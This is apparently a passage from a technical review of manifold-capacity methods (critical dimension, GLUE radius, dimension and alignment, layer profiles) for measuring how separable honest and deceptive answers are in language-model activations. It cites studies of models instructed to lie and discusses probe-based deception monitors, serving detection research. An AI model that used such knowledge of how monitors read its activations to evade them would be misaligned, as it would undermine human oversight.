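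Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues print a similar formula that projects *t* onto the span of two anchor points instead of onto the cone. The span allows negative weights, so the result doesn't depend on the labels. For the two activations in the example above, it gives *N*\* = 2 instead of 1. A formula in their appendix requires non-negative weights, but it gives about 1.8 because it also counts draws that point away from the cone, which should contribute nothing.

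Their appendix defines the critical dimension as the smallest number of random dimensions in which the classes stay separable at least half the time. In the example this number is 1, which matches the cone formula. Chou, Le and colleagues print the formula with the correction for draws that point away. The span may be shorthand, since projecting onto the cone and onto the span gives the same result once the right anchor points are found and both have positive weights. But a program that followed the printed span formula literally would give wrong values.

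### Shuffled labels and sample size

If *M* activations are at right angles to each other, step 4 keeps the positive overlaps between *t* and the signed points and sets the negative ones to zero. Each point contributes ½, so *N*\* is *M*/2. Amelunxen and colleagues list the same value for this cone. Real activations are not at right angles, but Cover's count is the same for any set of points in general position. The average of *N*\* over all labellings is therefore still *M*/2.

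For 256 answers with shuffled labels, *N*\* is therefore about 128 and the capacity is about 0.016. In general, the capacity for shuffled labels is 4/*M*, which gives 0.04 for 100 answers and 0.004 for 1,000, even within the same layer of the same model. With real labels, adding an answer can widen the cone but never narrow it, so the capacity never rises. Comparisons between layers or models therefore require the same number of answers for each. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use 50 points from each class, for which shuffled labels would give a capacity of about 0.04.

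The table shows the values between shuffled labels and easy separation as the centres of the two classes move apart. The example has 256 activations, centred on the origin. Each one is a distance of 1 from the centre of its class, in a direction at right angles to the directions of all the others.

| Distance between class centres | *N*\* | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | about 79 | 0.025 |
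| 0.6 | about 29 | 0.07 |
| 2 | about 6 | 0.33 |

A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly in every row, including the first, where the classes have the same centre. The training accuracy of a probe would therefore not differ between rows.

Shuffling the labels should preserve the number of answers in each class. Chung and colleagues note that random points become much easier to separate when one label is rare, provided the boundary need not pass through the origin. If only 5% of the answers are deceptive, then 5% of the shuffled labels should be "deceptive" too. Capacity also varies somewhat between shuffles, so judging whether a value of, say, 0.02 is higher than chance requires several shuffles.

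### Where the origin is

The cone formula allows only boundaries that pass through the origin, so the capacity depends on where the origin is. The effect is easiest to see with one honest and one deceptive activation. Let *θ* be the angle between them as seen from the origin. After the honest one changes sign, the angle between the signed points is π − *θ*. The draws that fall between the signed points contribute (π − *θ*)/π to the average, and the draws that land closest to one of the two edges contribute another ½ in total. All other draws contribute nothing. So *N*\* = 3/2 − *θ*/π and

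capacity = 2/(3/2 − *θ*/π)

The capacity is 2 when the activations are at right angles. It approaches 4/3 as the angle between them shrinks to zero and reaches 4 when they point in opposite directions. Adding the same large vector to both activations does not change the distance between them, but it makes them point in nearly the same direction, so the capacity falls towards 4/3. Subtracting their mean makes them point in opposite directions and raises the capacity to 4.

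With many activations, the effect depends on the direction of the shared mean. If the mean is at right angles to all the differences between activations, it adds at most 1 to *N*\*. This makes little difference if *N*\* is 128, but if *N*\* is 3 it can lower the capacity from 0.67 to 0.5. The effect can be much larger if the mean points in the direction that separates the classes. On the sheet of paper, for example, the honest dots might fill a tall rectangle between 1 and 2 centimetres from the left edge, and the deceptive dots another between 3 and 4. If both rectangles stand on the bottom edge and the origin is the bottom-left corner, no line through the origin separates them. Subtracting the overall mean puts the origin midway between the rectangles, where a vertical line through it separates them.

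Chung and colleagues consider a boundary through the origin reasonable when the two classes have the same statistics, and they add an offset when they do not. An ordinary probe already has an offset, so it can adjust to a shared mean. A study of capacity therefore needs to report whether it centred the activations. Chance separation remains just as much of a problem after centring. For 256 activations in general position in 4,096 dimensions, centring makes only two labellings inseparable, the ones that put every answer in the same class.

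Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step before training a probe, also changes the capacity because it changes the angles between activations, but it does not affect whether the classes are separable. Making a single activation longer or shorter, without changing its direction from the origin, leaves the cone unchanged.

### Compared with a trained probe

Chun and colleagues point out that a probe's accuracy can change with the penalty on large weights, the optimisation method, when training stops, how unequal classes are handled, and how the data are split into training and test sets. They also cite earlier work, including Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper on control tasks, showing that probes can reach high accuracy even on random tasks. A high score may therefore reflect the number of dimensions available to the probe, and a control task with meaningless labels helps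 to reveal this.

Shuffled labels serve the same purpose for capacity. Even without held-out answers, a capacity of about 0.016 for 256 answers indicates that the answers are no easier to separate by their real labels than by random ones.

The formula has no settings to tune, but the researcher still chooses the layer, the token, the number of answers, the centring and the scaling. Reporting only the highest capacity across all layers selects a favourable result, just as reporting only the best of many probes does. Shuffling the labels and searching all the layers again would show how high the best value gets by chance.

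Computing capacity does not produce a boundary that can be tested on held-out answers. Calculating it separately on two halves of the data shows whether the value is stable, but getting the same value does not mean that one boundary works for both halves. Capacity and probe accuracy are more informative together than either is alone. Chun and colleagues trained probes on the same activations they used to compute capacity, and in their reasoning experiments capacity fell almost to the level of random labels while probe accuracy stayed above 90%.

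### One manifold per scenario

A researcher can make a separate manifold for each scenario instead of putting all the deceptive answers into one. For example, 20 scenarios in which the model answers honestly and 20 in which it deceives, with 25 answers to each, give 40 manifolds. The theory of Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues lets the researcher choose which labellings of the manifolds to consider, and so compare *N*\* for the honest and deceptive labels with *N*\* for random labels. Each random label applies to a whole scenario, so all 25 answers to it still share a label.

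The comparison matters because answers to the same scenario tend to resemble each other. Suppose the answers to each scenario form a tight cluster, and the 40 clusters are in general position. If we shuffle the labels of the 1,000 individual answers, *N*\* is about 500. If we shuffle the labels of whole scenarios, each cluster acts almost like a single point and *N*\* is about 20. An *N*\* of 20 for the honest and deceptive labels would look 25 times better than the first baseline, but we would expect the same value from dividing the scenarios into two groups at random.

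If the honest and deceptive labels give a lower *N*\* than nearly all random labels, the model's activations distinguish honest from deceptive scenarios better than they distinguish arbitrary groups of the same scenarios. The number of scenarios limits how strong this evidence can be. With five of each kind, there are 252 ways to choose which five to call deceptive, but only 126 distinct comparisons, because swapping the two labels leaves *N*\* unchanged. Even the best possible result therefore has a 1 in 126 chance of arising from random labels. With three of each kind, the chance is 1 in 10.

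This set-up also comes closer to the assumptions of Chung and colleagues, since there are many manifolds and the labels in the baseline are random. Their theory predicts that if the manifolds have different shapes, the number of dimensions used per manifold is the average over the different kinds. If each honest scenario uses 1 dimension and each deceptive scenario uses 9, the average is 5 and the capacity, now the number of scenarios divided by *N*\*, is 0.2. The capacity would be the same if every scenario used 5 dimensions, so capacity alone cannot show that the deceptive scenarios are more varied.

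Randomly labeling whole scenarios does not control for a difference between all the honest scenarios and all the deceptive ones. If all 20 deceptive scenarios contain an instruction to lie and none of the honest ones do, the true labels will give a higher capacity than random labels even if the activations reflect only the instruction. It would be better to write an honest and a deceptive version of each scenario that differ as little as possible, and to make random labels by swapping the labels within some of the pairs. With 20 pairs, there are 524,288 different ways to split the versions into two classes, and each topic appears equally often in both classes every time.

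## Radius, dimension and alignment of the two classes

Two layers of a model can have the same capacity for different reasons. In one layer, the deceptive answers might form a compact cloud close to the cloud of honest answers. In the other, both clouds might be large but far apart. To explain a capacity value, a researcher has to relate it to properties of the clouds, such as their size, the number of directions in which they vary, and whether they vary in the same directions. The standard method starts from anchor points, which the capacity calculation produces.

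### Anchor points

For each random draw *t*, the capacity calculation finds the non-negative weights that bring the sum of the signed activations as close as possible to *t*. The anchor point of the deceptive class for that draw is the weighted average of the deceptive activations:

*s* = Σ *λ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *λ*ᵢ

If only two deceptive answers have positive weights, 0.6 and 0.2, the anchor point lies on the line between them, three quarters of the way from the answer with the smaller weight to the one with the larger. The honest class has its own anchor point, and both points move as *t* changes.

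Chung and colleagues treat the anchor point as a support vector for a whole manifold. Support vectors are the points that touch the margin of the widest-margin boundary, and they alone determine its position. For some draws, the whole class is already on the correct side and contributes nothing to the critical dimension *N*\*, so its anchor point is by convention the point closest to the boundary. For other draws, the boundary would cut through the class and has to move until it only touches it. The anchor point is where they touch. If the class is so large that the boundary has to run parallel to it, the anchor point lies inside the class.

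An anchor point is often a weighted average of several answers, so it may not be close to any real answer. Answers that often receive large weights have the most influence on measures calculated from anchor points. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* notes that these measures can therefore differ from measures of a manifold's shape on its own.

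### Radius and dimension

Let *s*₁ be the displacement of the anchor point from the centre of its class, in units that put the centre at a distance of 1 from the origin. Chung and colleagues define the radius *R* and dimension *D* by averaging over draws:

*R*² = average of ‖*s*₁‖²

*D* = average of (*t* · *s*₁ / ‖*s*₁‖)²

The radius is the typical length of the displacement. The dimension *D* is 10 if the class is a ball that extends equally in 10 directions. Within those directions, the displacement always lies along the same line as *t*, so *D* is the average squared length of a vector of 10 standard normal numbers. If the class is a thin needle, the displacement lies along the needle for every draw, and *D* is 1.

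Chung and colleagues found that these two numbers are nearly enough to predict the capacity of a class with a complicated shape, as long as *D* is at least about 5. The capacity is close to that of a ball with the same radius and dimension. One can also treat the class as a single point that has to keep a certain margin from the boundary, and put this margin into Gardner's formula for points:

*κ* = *R*√*D* / √(1 + *R*²)

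The numerator is roughly the distance the centre must be from the boundary for the whole class to fit on the correct side. With *D* = 10 and *R* = 1, the margin is 2.24 and each class uses about 6 dimensions. If *R* is much smaller than 1/√*D*, the class uses little more than the half dimension a point uses. A class that varies in 100 directions therefore needs a radius well below 0.1 to be almost as easy to separate as a point.

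### Splitting the critical dimension into factors

These definitions take no account of how the two classes lie relative to each other. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, introduced a framework, known as GLUE, that works from the measured manifolds and includes the relations between them. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues give its main formula as

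*N*\* = *P* · *D* / (*Ψ* · (1 + *R*⁻²))

Here *P* is the number of manifolds, which is 2 for one honest and one deceptive class. *D* and *R* are now called the effective dimension and effective radius, and *Ψ* is the utility, a number between 0 and 1.

The definitions split each anchor point into a centre *s*₀, which is its average over all draws, and the displacement *s*₁ from that centre. They also use three averages, *A*, *B* and *C*. *A* is *N*\* itself, the average squared length of the projection of *t* onto the cone. For a single class, the others are

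*B* = average of (*t* · *s*₁)² / ‖*s*₁‖²

*C* = average of (*t* · *s*₁)² / (‖*s*₀‖² + ‖*s*₁‖²)

With two classes, matrices replace the denominators so that the calculation takes account of any overlap between the directions of the two classes. Then

*D* = *B*/*P*, *R*² = *C*/(*B* − *C*) and *Ψ* = *C*/*A*

Since 1 + *R*⁻² equals *B*/*C*, the right-hand side of the main formula reduces to *A* for any data. The formula is therefore an identity, so finding that it holds in a language model would not be evidence that the framework suits language models. Chou, Le and colleagues give an approximate version that leaves out utility.

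The table shows how *N*\* changes when the radius or the dimension halves and the utility stays at 0.9. These values are realistic, at least for vision, since Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues measured effective dimensions between about 6 and 13 and utilities between 0.89 and 0.96 in networks trained to classify images.

| *D* | *R* | *N*\* | Capacity | What could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
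| 10 | 1 | 11.1 | 0.18 | (starting point) |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.45 | The lies are more alike, or the class centres are further apart |
| 5 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.36 | The lies vary in fewer ways, or in the same ways as the honest answers |

*D* and *R* combine both classes, so a change in the honest answers could have had the same effect. A dimension of 10 could come from honest answers that vary in 2 directions and deceptive answers that vary in 18. Studies that draw conclusions about lies should report the measures for each class separately.

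In practice, utility would fall below 0.9 as the radius shrinks. With utility fixed at 0.9, the formula would give an *N*\* of 0.2 at a radius of 0.1 and *D* = 10, which is impossible because even a cone consisting of a single ray has an *N*\* of ½. For two unrelated classes of this size, the ball approximation gives an *N*\* of about 1.6, which implies a utility of 0.12. At a radius of 0.5, it gives an *N*\* of 5.9 instead of the 4.4 in the table, which implies a utility of 0.67.

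Utility is roughly the share of *N*\* that comes from variation within the classes, and the rest comes from having to separate their centres. Utility therefore approaches zero as the classes shrink to points, as Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues note. Elsewhere they associate high utility with compact classes, which is hard to reconcile with this definition. When utility is low, making the lies even more alike would hardly improve separability.

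### Alignment between the classes

Effective radius and dimension partly reflect how the classes lie relative to each other, but GLUE also has separate measures for this. Centre alignment compares the directions of the two class centres from the origin. Axis alignment compares the displacements of the two anchor points in the same draw, and centre-axis alignment compares one class's centre with the other's displacement. Chou, Le and colleagues define all three as absolute values of dot products, so they quadruple if every activation doubles in length. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) divides centre and axis alignment by the lengths of the vectors, giving values between 0 and 1.

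The absolute value of centre alignment is misleading when there are just two classes with fixed labels. A high value is supposed to mean that the classes are hard to separate. Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, calculated that correlated centres have the same effect on spherical manifolds as moving the spheres closer together. With two classes, however, the absolute value is about 1 both when the class means point in almost the same direction, which makes the classes hard to separate, and when they point in opposite directions, which makes them easy to separate. Keeping the sign distinguishes these cases. If a researcher subtracts the overall mean from two classes of equal size, the class means always point in opposite directions, so the absolute value will be close to 1 at almost every layer.

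The position of the origin also affects the two kinds of radius differently. Suppose two classes each have a spread of 1, and their centres are each 1 from the origin, in directions at right angles to each other. Both definitions give a radius of about 1. Now add the same component to every activation, at right angles to everything else, so that the centres are twice as far from the origin. The radius of Chung and colleagues falls to 0.5, although the classes are no easier to separate. The GLUE radius stays at about 1. For two classes that vary in many unrelated directions, it is about √2 times the spread divided by the distance between the centres, which the added component does not change. If activations share a large common component, the GLUE radius is the safer choice.

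Chou, Le and colleagues report that capacity rises with axis alignment, that is, when the classes vary in similar directions, whereas Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues write that it falls. Chou, Le and colleagues appear to be right. When the classes are very large, the boundary has to run parallel to every direction in which either class varies. If honest answers vary in 10 directions and deceptive answers in 10 others, this uses up 20 dimensions. If both vary in the same 10, it uses up only 10, which makes separation easier. Wakhloo and colleagues likewise find that, for spheres, correlated axes act like smaller radii.

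Shared variation also lowers the effective dimension. In the example with 10 shared directions, GLUE counts them once and divides them between the two classes, which gives *D* = 5 instead of 10. The same could happen in a deception study that uses the same questions for both classes, because the topics then add similar variation to each. This could lower the effective dimension even if the lies vary just as much.

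### Tests on synthetic clouds

To check that the measures recover known properties, Chou, Le and colleagues generated pairs of random clouds of 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions. They varied the true dimension from 2 to 10 and the true radius from 0.8 to 2, and the effective dimension and radius tracked these changes. Then they fixed the dimension at 4 and the radius at 1, and varied the correlations between centres and between axes from 0 to 0.8. The alignment measures tracked these changes too, but strongly correlated centres also raised the effective radius, and strongly correlated axes lowered the effective dimension.

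Because of these side effects, which follow from the definitions, a lower effective dimension does not by itself show that either class has become simpler. The test clouds were also easy cases, since each was a single round cloud that varied in at most 10 directions. Deceptive answers may vary in many more directions, by very different amounts, and may form separate groups.

### Other measures with similar names

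Papers on language models often report a "dimension" or "spread" computed without anchor points. In the table, *v*ᵢ is the variance of a class along its *i*-th principal direction, ordered from largest to smallest, and *p*ᵢ is *v*ᵢ divided by the total variance.

| Measure | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | (Σ *v*ᵢ)² / Σ *v*ᵢ² | Number of directions with substantial variance |
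| Effective rank | exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ) | The same, with more weight on minor directions |
| Numerical rank | Number of *v*ᵢ that are at least *v*₁/1000 | Directions with more than negligible variance |
| Nearest-neighbour intrinsic dimension | *n* / Σ ln(*r*₂/*r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances from each of the *n* points to its two nearest neighbours | Number of directions in which one can move locally within the cloud |
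| Maximum pairwise distance | Largest ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖ | Distance between the two most extreme points |
| Fisher ratio | (difference between class means)² / (sum of class variances), along one direction | Separation between classes relative to their spread |

All of these measures except the Fisher ratio describe one class in isolation. Moving the honest answers closer to the deceptive ones doesn't change the participation ratio of the deceptive answers, but it can change the effective measures.

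Chung and colleagues studied an ellipsoid for which measures of dimension differ widely. It extends in 200 directions, with a radius of *r* in 10 of them and 0.1*r* in the other 190. Its numerical rank is 200, because the smaller variances are a hundredth of the largest, above the cut-off of a thousandth. Its effective rank is about 25 and its participation ratio about 14. When *r* is below about 0.3, the anchor-based dimension is also about 14, because the 190 short directions hardly affect where the boundary can go.

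If the same ellipsoid grows, its short directions also become long enough to obstruct the boundary, and the anchor-based dimension rises towards 200. The participation ratio stays at 14 because it depends only on the ellipsoid's proportions. Deceptive activations with a low participation ratio may therefore still be hard to separate from honest ones.

Nearest-neighbour dimension can differ from both. A long curve that winds through 100 dimensions has a nearest-neighbour dimension of 1, since the only directions along it are forwards and backwards. But separating the curve from another class with a flat boundary is as hard as separating a solid that fills the space between its bends. The theory treats each class as its convex hull, which includes every point on a straight line between two members of the class.

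The Fisher ratio comes closer to measuring separability, but researchers usually calculate it along the best direction, so, like the margin, it doesn't measure how the classes overlap in other directions. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues use the example of two elongated clouds side by side. If the centre of each cloud lies two horizontal standard deviations from a vertical boundary, the Fisher ratio is 8, however tall the clouds are. But along a 45-degree diagonal, the best achievable accuracy is 98% when the vertical spread is a tenth of the horizontal spread, 92% when the two are equal, and 58% when the vertical spread is ten times larger. The critical dimension rises as the vertical spread grows.

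### The effect of sample size

Most of these measures depend on how many answers a researcher collects. The maximum pairwise distance can only grow or stay the same as answers are added. The participation ratio of *n* answers can't exceed *n* − 1, because *n* points span at most *n* − 1 directions around their mean. If a class varies equally in *d* directions, the measured ratio is about 1/(1/*d* + 1/*n*). With *d* = 100, this gives 33 for 50 answers, 67 for 200 and 91 for 1,000.

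The effective dimension can grow even faster. If all activations are at right angles to one another and the labels are random, *N*\* is half the total number of answers. In this case, the GLUE definitions give a radius of about 1.5 and a utility of about 1 at any sample size, so all the growth in *N*\* appears as growth in dimension. The effective dimension is about 21 with 30 answers per class, 36 with 50 and 93 with 128, although the data have no structure.

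Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues use 30 points per class and Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues use 50, so the dimensions in the two papers aren't directly comparable. The dimensions of 6 to 13 for image classes are at least well below the 36 that structureless data would give for the same number of points. A study of deception could plot the effective dimension against sample size to see whether it levels off. To reduce the noise from choosing a particular subset, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues repeat each measurement 50 times, with 200 random draws of *t* each time.

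### A deceptive class made of several clusters

A "deceptive" label can cover flattery, sabotage, denial of knowledge and false claims to be human. If the model represents these differently, the deceptive class may consist of several clusters that are far apart, and a single radius and dimension would describe none of them.

Suppose there are two kinds of lie, and each forms a ball-shaped cluster with a radius of 0.1 that varies equally in 20 directions. Each cluster's centre is at a distance of 1 from the midpoint between them. The spread of the whole class is about 1, ten times that of either cluster. Nearly all of the class's variance is along the line between the clusters, so its participation ratio is about 1. Its dimension from anchor points is about 2 if the class is small compared with its distance from the origin. Lies of each kind are very similar to one another and vary in 20 directions,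 but a researcher who saw only the measurements for the whole class might conclude that lies vary widely along one or two directions.

The convex hull is also a problem because it includes the empty space between the clusters. If the honest answers lie in that space, no flat boundary can separate them from the deceptive class, even though one could easily separate them from either cluster alone. This may happen in practice, since Moustafa and colleagues found reversed scores for denials of hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if some kinds of lie lay on opposite sides of the honest answers.

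One remedy is to treat each kind of lie as its own manifold, measure its radius and dimension, and calculate *N*\* between it and the honest answers. If *N*\* is low for every kind of lie but high for the pooled class, each kind is easy to detect separately, but few readouts will detect them all. The researcher has to choose the kinds in advance or find them with a clustering algorithm, which may well group the answers by topic or length instead.

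### What the factors can explain

The GLUE formula is a product, so we can divide any change in *N*\* exactly among its factors. Suppose that between two layers the dimension falls from 10 to 8, the radius from 1 to 0.8 and the utility from 0.9 to 0.85. The change in dimension multiplies *N*\* by 0.80, the change in radius by 0.78 and the change in utility by 1.06. Together they reduce *N*\* from 11.1 to about 7.3. The later layer therefore separates the classes more easily, mainly because they are more compact and vary in fewer independent directions.

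The radius, dimension and alignment of the two classes don't show which features of the answers the activations represent. Rotating all the activations together leaves these factors unchanged, so they cannot be used to identify a direction that stands for an intention to deceive. A small radius could mean that the model represents all lies in much the same way, or only that every deceptive prompt used similar wording. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues interpret a low effective dimension as a sign that a network is using a smaller set of features, but they do not identify the features and leave causal mechanisms to future work.

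One can test how much the radius matters by editing the recorded activations, for example by moving every deceptive one halfway towards the centre of its class, and recalculating *N*\*. This would show how the spread of the deceptive activations affects a readout, but it would not explain why the model lied, because the model never runs on the edited points. To investigate that, one would have to change the activations while the model is writing and see whether its answers change.

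A researcher can trace the anchor points to particular answers by averaging the weight each answer receives over all the draws. They can then read the answers with the highest averages, which constrain the boundary most. Some may be honest answers with the wrong label, or role-play that deceives nobody. Correcting or removing these could change the radius and dimension considerably, even though the model and its activations stay the same.

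## How separability changes across layers and tokens

Capacity, radius and dimension describe the activations at one layer and one token. Researchers repeat the measurement at every layer and plot the results against depth to find where in a model two classes become separable. They can also repeat it at each token in the text.

### Reading a layer profile

To make a layer profile for 256 answers from a 32-layer model, a researcher records the activation of the same token at every layer, which gives 32 sets of 256 points. The answers, the labels and the capacity expected from shuffled labels (about 0.016) are the same for every layer, so differences between layers come from the model's processing.

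Many studies record activations at the last token of the prompt, which is often the same token in every prompt. In models such as Llama, which encode word order only through attention, the activation at that token is then identical for all prompts before the first layer, so the classes can't be separated there. Any later difference must come from earlier tokens. In an image network, a rise in capacity means that later layers have made existing information easier to read, but at a single token of a language model it can also mean that attention has just brought the information in from earlier tokens.

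Capacity can fall without the model erasing anything, because variation unrelated to the difference between the classes can grow. In the earlier example with 256 activations, the capacity is 0.33 when the class centres are 2 apart and each activation is 1 from its centre. If later layers leave the centres where they are but move each activation to 3.3 from its centre, the capacity drops to 0.07.

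Some papers divide each capacity value by the capacity at the first layer, and others divide it by the capacity of randomly grouped points. Capacity can double relative to the first layer and still be close to chance if it started at chance.

### Image, speech and text networks

The earliest profiles come from networks that classify photographs. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* covers two of them, AlexNet and VGG-16. In the raw pixels, photographs of the same kind of object were about as hard to separate from the rest as randomly grouped photographs. Most of the increase in capacity occurred in the last layers, where it reached about ten times the random level. In AlexNet, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. The same network with random weights improved very little, so training accounts for most of the change.

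The shape of a profile also depends on which label is measured. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2020) trained two networks of the same design, one to recognise words and the other to identify speakers. They used capacity to measure the separability of 50 words, each spoken by 50 people, and of 50 speakers, each saying 50 words. In the network trained on words, capacity for words rose with depth, while capacity for speakers fell below its level in an untrained network. In the network trained on speakers, capacity rose for speakers but not for words.

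Stephenson and colleagues also measured how capacity changes over time in Deep Speech 2, a speech-to-text network. Capacity for a word was at the random level long before and after someone spoke it, and peaked near the word at 3.6 times that level. When they measured all time steps together, capacity was only 1.4 times the random level. Averaging a language model's activations over a whole answer could hide a brief peak in the same way.

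*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to transformers. It studied vectors that change with context, taken from BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and the original OpenAI GPT, and grouped them by word, part of speech, type of meaning, type of named entity (such as a person or place), and depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Chun and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a study of static word embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence.

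BERT is trained to predict hidden words. When Mamou and colleagues hid a word and recorded the activation at its position, capacity rose with depth for every grouping except grammatical depth. When they left the word visible, capacity generally fell, most steeply when activations were grouped by word. A visible word is easy to identify in the first layers, and later layers mix in information from its neighbours. The direction of the trend therefore depends on whether the model has to infer the word.

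Earlier researchers had found that probes for parts of speech become more accurate with depth, which seems to contradict the falling capacity. Mamou and colleagues found the same rise when they trained probes on 80% of the data, but accuracy fell with depth when they trained on 10%. They attribute the conflict to the classes as a whole becoming more tangled while different uses of the same word, such as noun and verb, moved apart. A probe with enough examples could learn these smaller distinctions. Similarly, lies and honest answers could become easier to tell apart within each topic while becoming harder to separate overall.

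More recent models also tend to separate meanings better in deeper layers. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports this in 11 models across six scientific topics. Prompts that elicit structured reasoning increased the separation even when the surface content stayed the same.

### How prompts change capacity

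Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, studied how prompts affect capacity in Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the work on Gemma 2 2B. Both are base models, which are not specifically trained to follow instructions. Each test sentence had a sentiment, a topic and an intent, with five options for each. The model saw the sentence alone, after an instruction that listed the possible categories, or after up to 40 worked examples.

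At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8 onwards. Worked examples raised it further, but with five or fewer examples the model classified fewer sentences correctly than with the instruction. Capacity reflects how well a typical readout would separate the classes, whereas the model has to use its own output matrix. With only a few examples, the activations were better organised, but the output matrix was less effective at turning them into correct answers.

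Different sets of five examples gave accuracies from below 0.1 to about 0.6, but capacity at the final layer hardly changed, and the layer profiles of the best and worst runs were nearly identical. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from the readout. The lowest accuracies are consistent with this. Guessing among five categories would give an accuracy of 0.2, so in the worst runs the model must have favoured wrong categories or written something that was not a category, which also counted as an error.

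Honest and deceptive activations could also be far apart in a model whose answers do not reflect the difference. High capacity at the final layer would show that a readout could use the distinction, but the model's own output matrix might not.

Kirsanov and colleagues also measured how examples of one task affect the categories of another. At the last token, examples of an unrelated task raised capacity in earlier layers and lowered it in the final ones. The researchers suggest that the model drops features that are no longer needed to produce its output. If so, deception may be harder to detect in the final layers when the next token does not depend on it.

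The explanation of these changes uses the largest distance between two points in a class in place of the effective radius, and the participation ratio in place of the effective dimension. At the last token, capacity rose with the instruction and the participation ratio fell. The anchor-based effective dimension may not have fallen by the same amount.

### Separability during written reasoning

Chun and colleagues tracked capacity while models wrote out their reasoning. In one task, the models evaluated nested logical expressions made of "True", "False" and the operations "and", "or" and "xor" (true when exactly one input is true). Each expression in the main dataset contained 31 operations, which the models solved one at a time in a fixed order. In the other task, the models read a short description of an applicant and decided whether the person was eligible. They had to find facts such as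 age and income, compare each with a threshold, and combine the results. Each task had 256 items.

The main model was Ministral 3 8B Reasoning. It gave the right final answer for 99% of the logical expressions when it wrote out the steps, and for 59% when it had to answer immediately. It made no mistakes on the standard eligibility task.

Activations are hard to compare across items because the texts differ in length, so the hundredth token may belong to a different step in each. Chun and colleagues therefore made the model use a fixed format, with a header, a line for the inputs and a line for the result of every logical operation. They recorded the activation at the end of each marker. The result marker ended just before the model wrote "True" or "False". They grouped the 256 activations by the correct value of one operation, calculated the capacity, and repeated this for the other operations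 and markers.

At layer 20, capacity for an operation rose as the model wrote the inputs, peaked just before it wrote the result, and then fell close to the random baseline. When a later operation needed that result, capacity rose again to a lower peak. The same pattern appeared in the eligibility task. It also appeared on logical expressions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b gave the right final answer to only 78% of them. In a version of the eligibility task where the model reasoned in ordinary sentences, the pattern appeared in Ministral, which answered 83% of the items correctly, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 65% correctly.

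The second peak does not depend on the model writing out the earlier results again. The model normally repeats an earlier result when it uses it, so the activations might have separated only because the word was about to appear. Chun and colleagues tested this by telling the model to write asterisks in place of the inputs, and capacity for the earlier results still rose.

In a map of all layers and markers, capacity first rose in layers 13 to 15, while the model was writing the header and the inputs. By the token just before the result, it had risen in all layers. Afterwards, capacity stayed raised in the early layers but quickly fell in the middle layers. The profile from a single recorded token would therefore depend on which token was chosen.

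Capacity can also be high at two tokens that need different boundaries. Chun and colleagues found the widest-margin boundaries between each operation's results and compared the directions perpendicular to them. The direction that separated the results while the model was solving the operation was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated them when the model used the result later. A probe trained at one of these tokens could therefore fail at the other.

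### Retained and ready information

While the model worked on the next two operations, probes still recovered the old result with more than 90% accuracy, even though that result's capacity was close to the baseline. Chun and colleagues take the high probe accuracy to mean that the model retains the result, and the low capacity to mean that it no longer has the result ready for use.

Both measurements can be correct because a probe can be trained to find the best direction, while capacity depends on random projections. Suppose a class varies equally in 1,000 directions, and a boundary perpendicular to one of them classifies 90% of the points correctly. After a projection onto 100 random dimensions, the best boundary classifies only about 66% correctly. Capacity also requires every point to be on the correct side of the boundary, which a probe with 90% accuracy does not achieve.

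Chun and colleagues suggest that the model rotates old results out of the directions it uses for computation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because rotating all the activations together would leave capacity unchanged. Capacity would fall if the model moved the old result into directions where the activations vary more for other reasons, or if the difference between the classes shrank relative to that variation.

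It is also uncertain whether high capacity makes information ready for the model to use. A later layer has fixed weights and could read a result from one particular direction, even if a typical readout would do poorly. The timing of the peaks and the test with asterisks support Chun and colleagues' interpretation. They also found that the model attended more strongly to the earlier results it needed when those results had higher capacity, with a correlation of 0.72. But they did not reduce the capacity inside the model and check whether its answers got worse, so they have not shown that its answers depend on high capacity.

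The study tested only small and medium-sized models, on two tasks with a fixed structure. The results don't show whether the pattern holds in models with 70 billion parameters or more, or on open-ended problems. The method could also miss information that a model stores in a form no flat boundary can capture.

If this distinction also holds for deception, a monitoring system that uses a trained probe would only need the model to retain the relevant information. A researcher who wants to know when a model is choosing to deceive might learn more by measuring capacity at several tokens before the false claim. But free-form honest and deceptive answers have no shared markers, so the researcher would first have to decide which tokens correspond.

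### Truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) profiled instructed deception layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the models factual statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan," with one of three instructions. One described the model as honest and asked it to assess the statement correctly, one described it as dishonest and asked for an incorrect assessment, and a neutral one did not mention honesty. The model had to reply "True" or "False", and they recorded its internal state at the last token before the reply.

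The models did not always follow the deceptive instruction. On simple affirmative statements, Llama was correct 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. On CommonClaim, a more varied set of general claims, the figures were 77% and 30% for Llama, and 79% and 43% for Gemma. Many of the activations recorded under the deceptive instruction therefore preceded correct answers.

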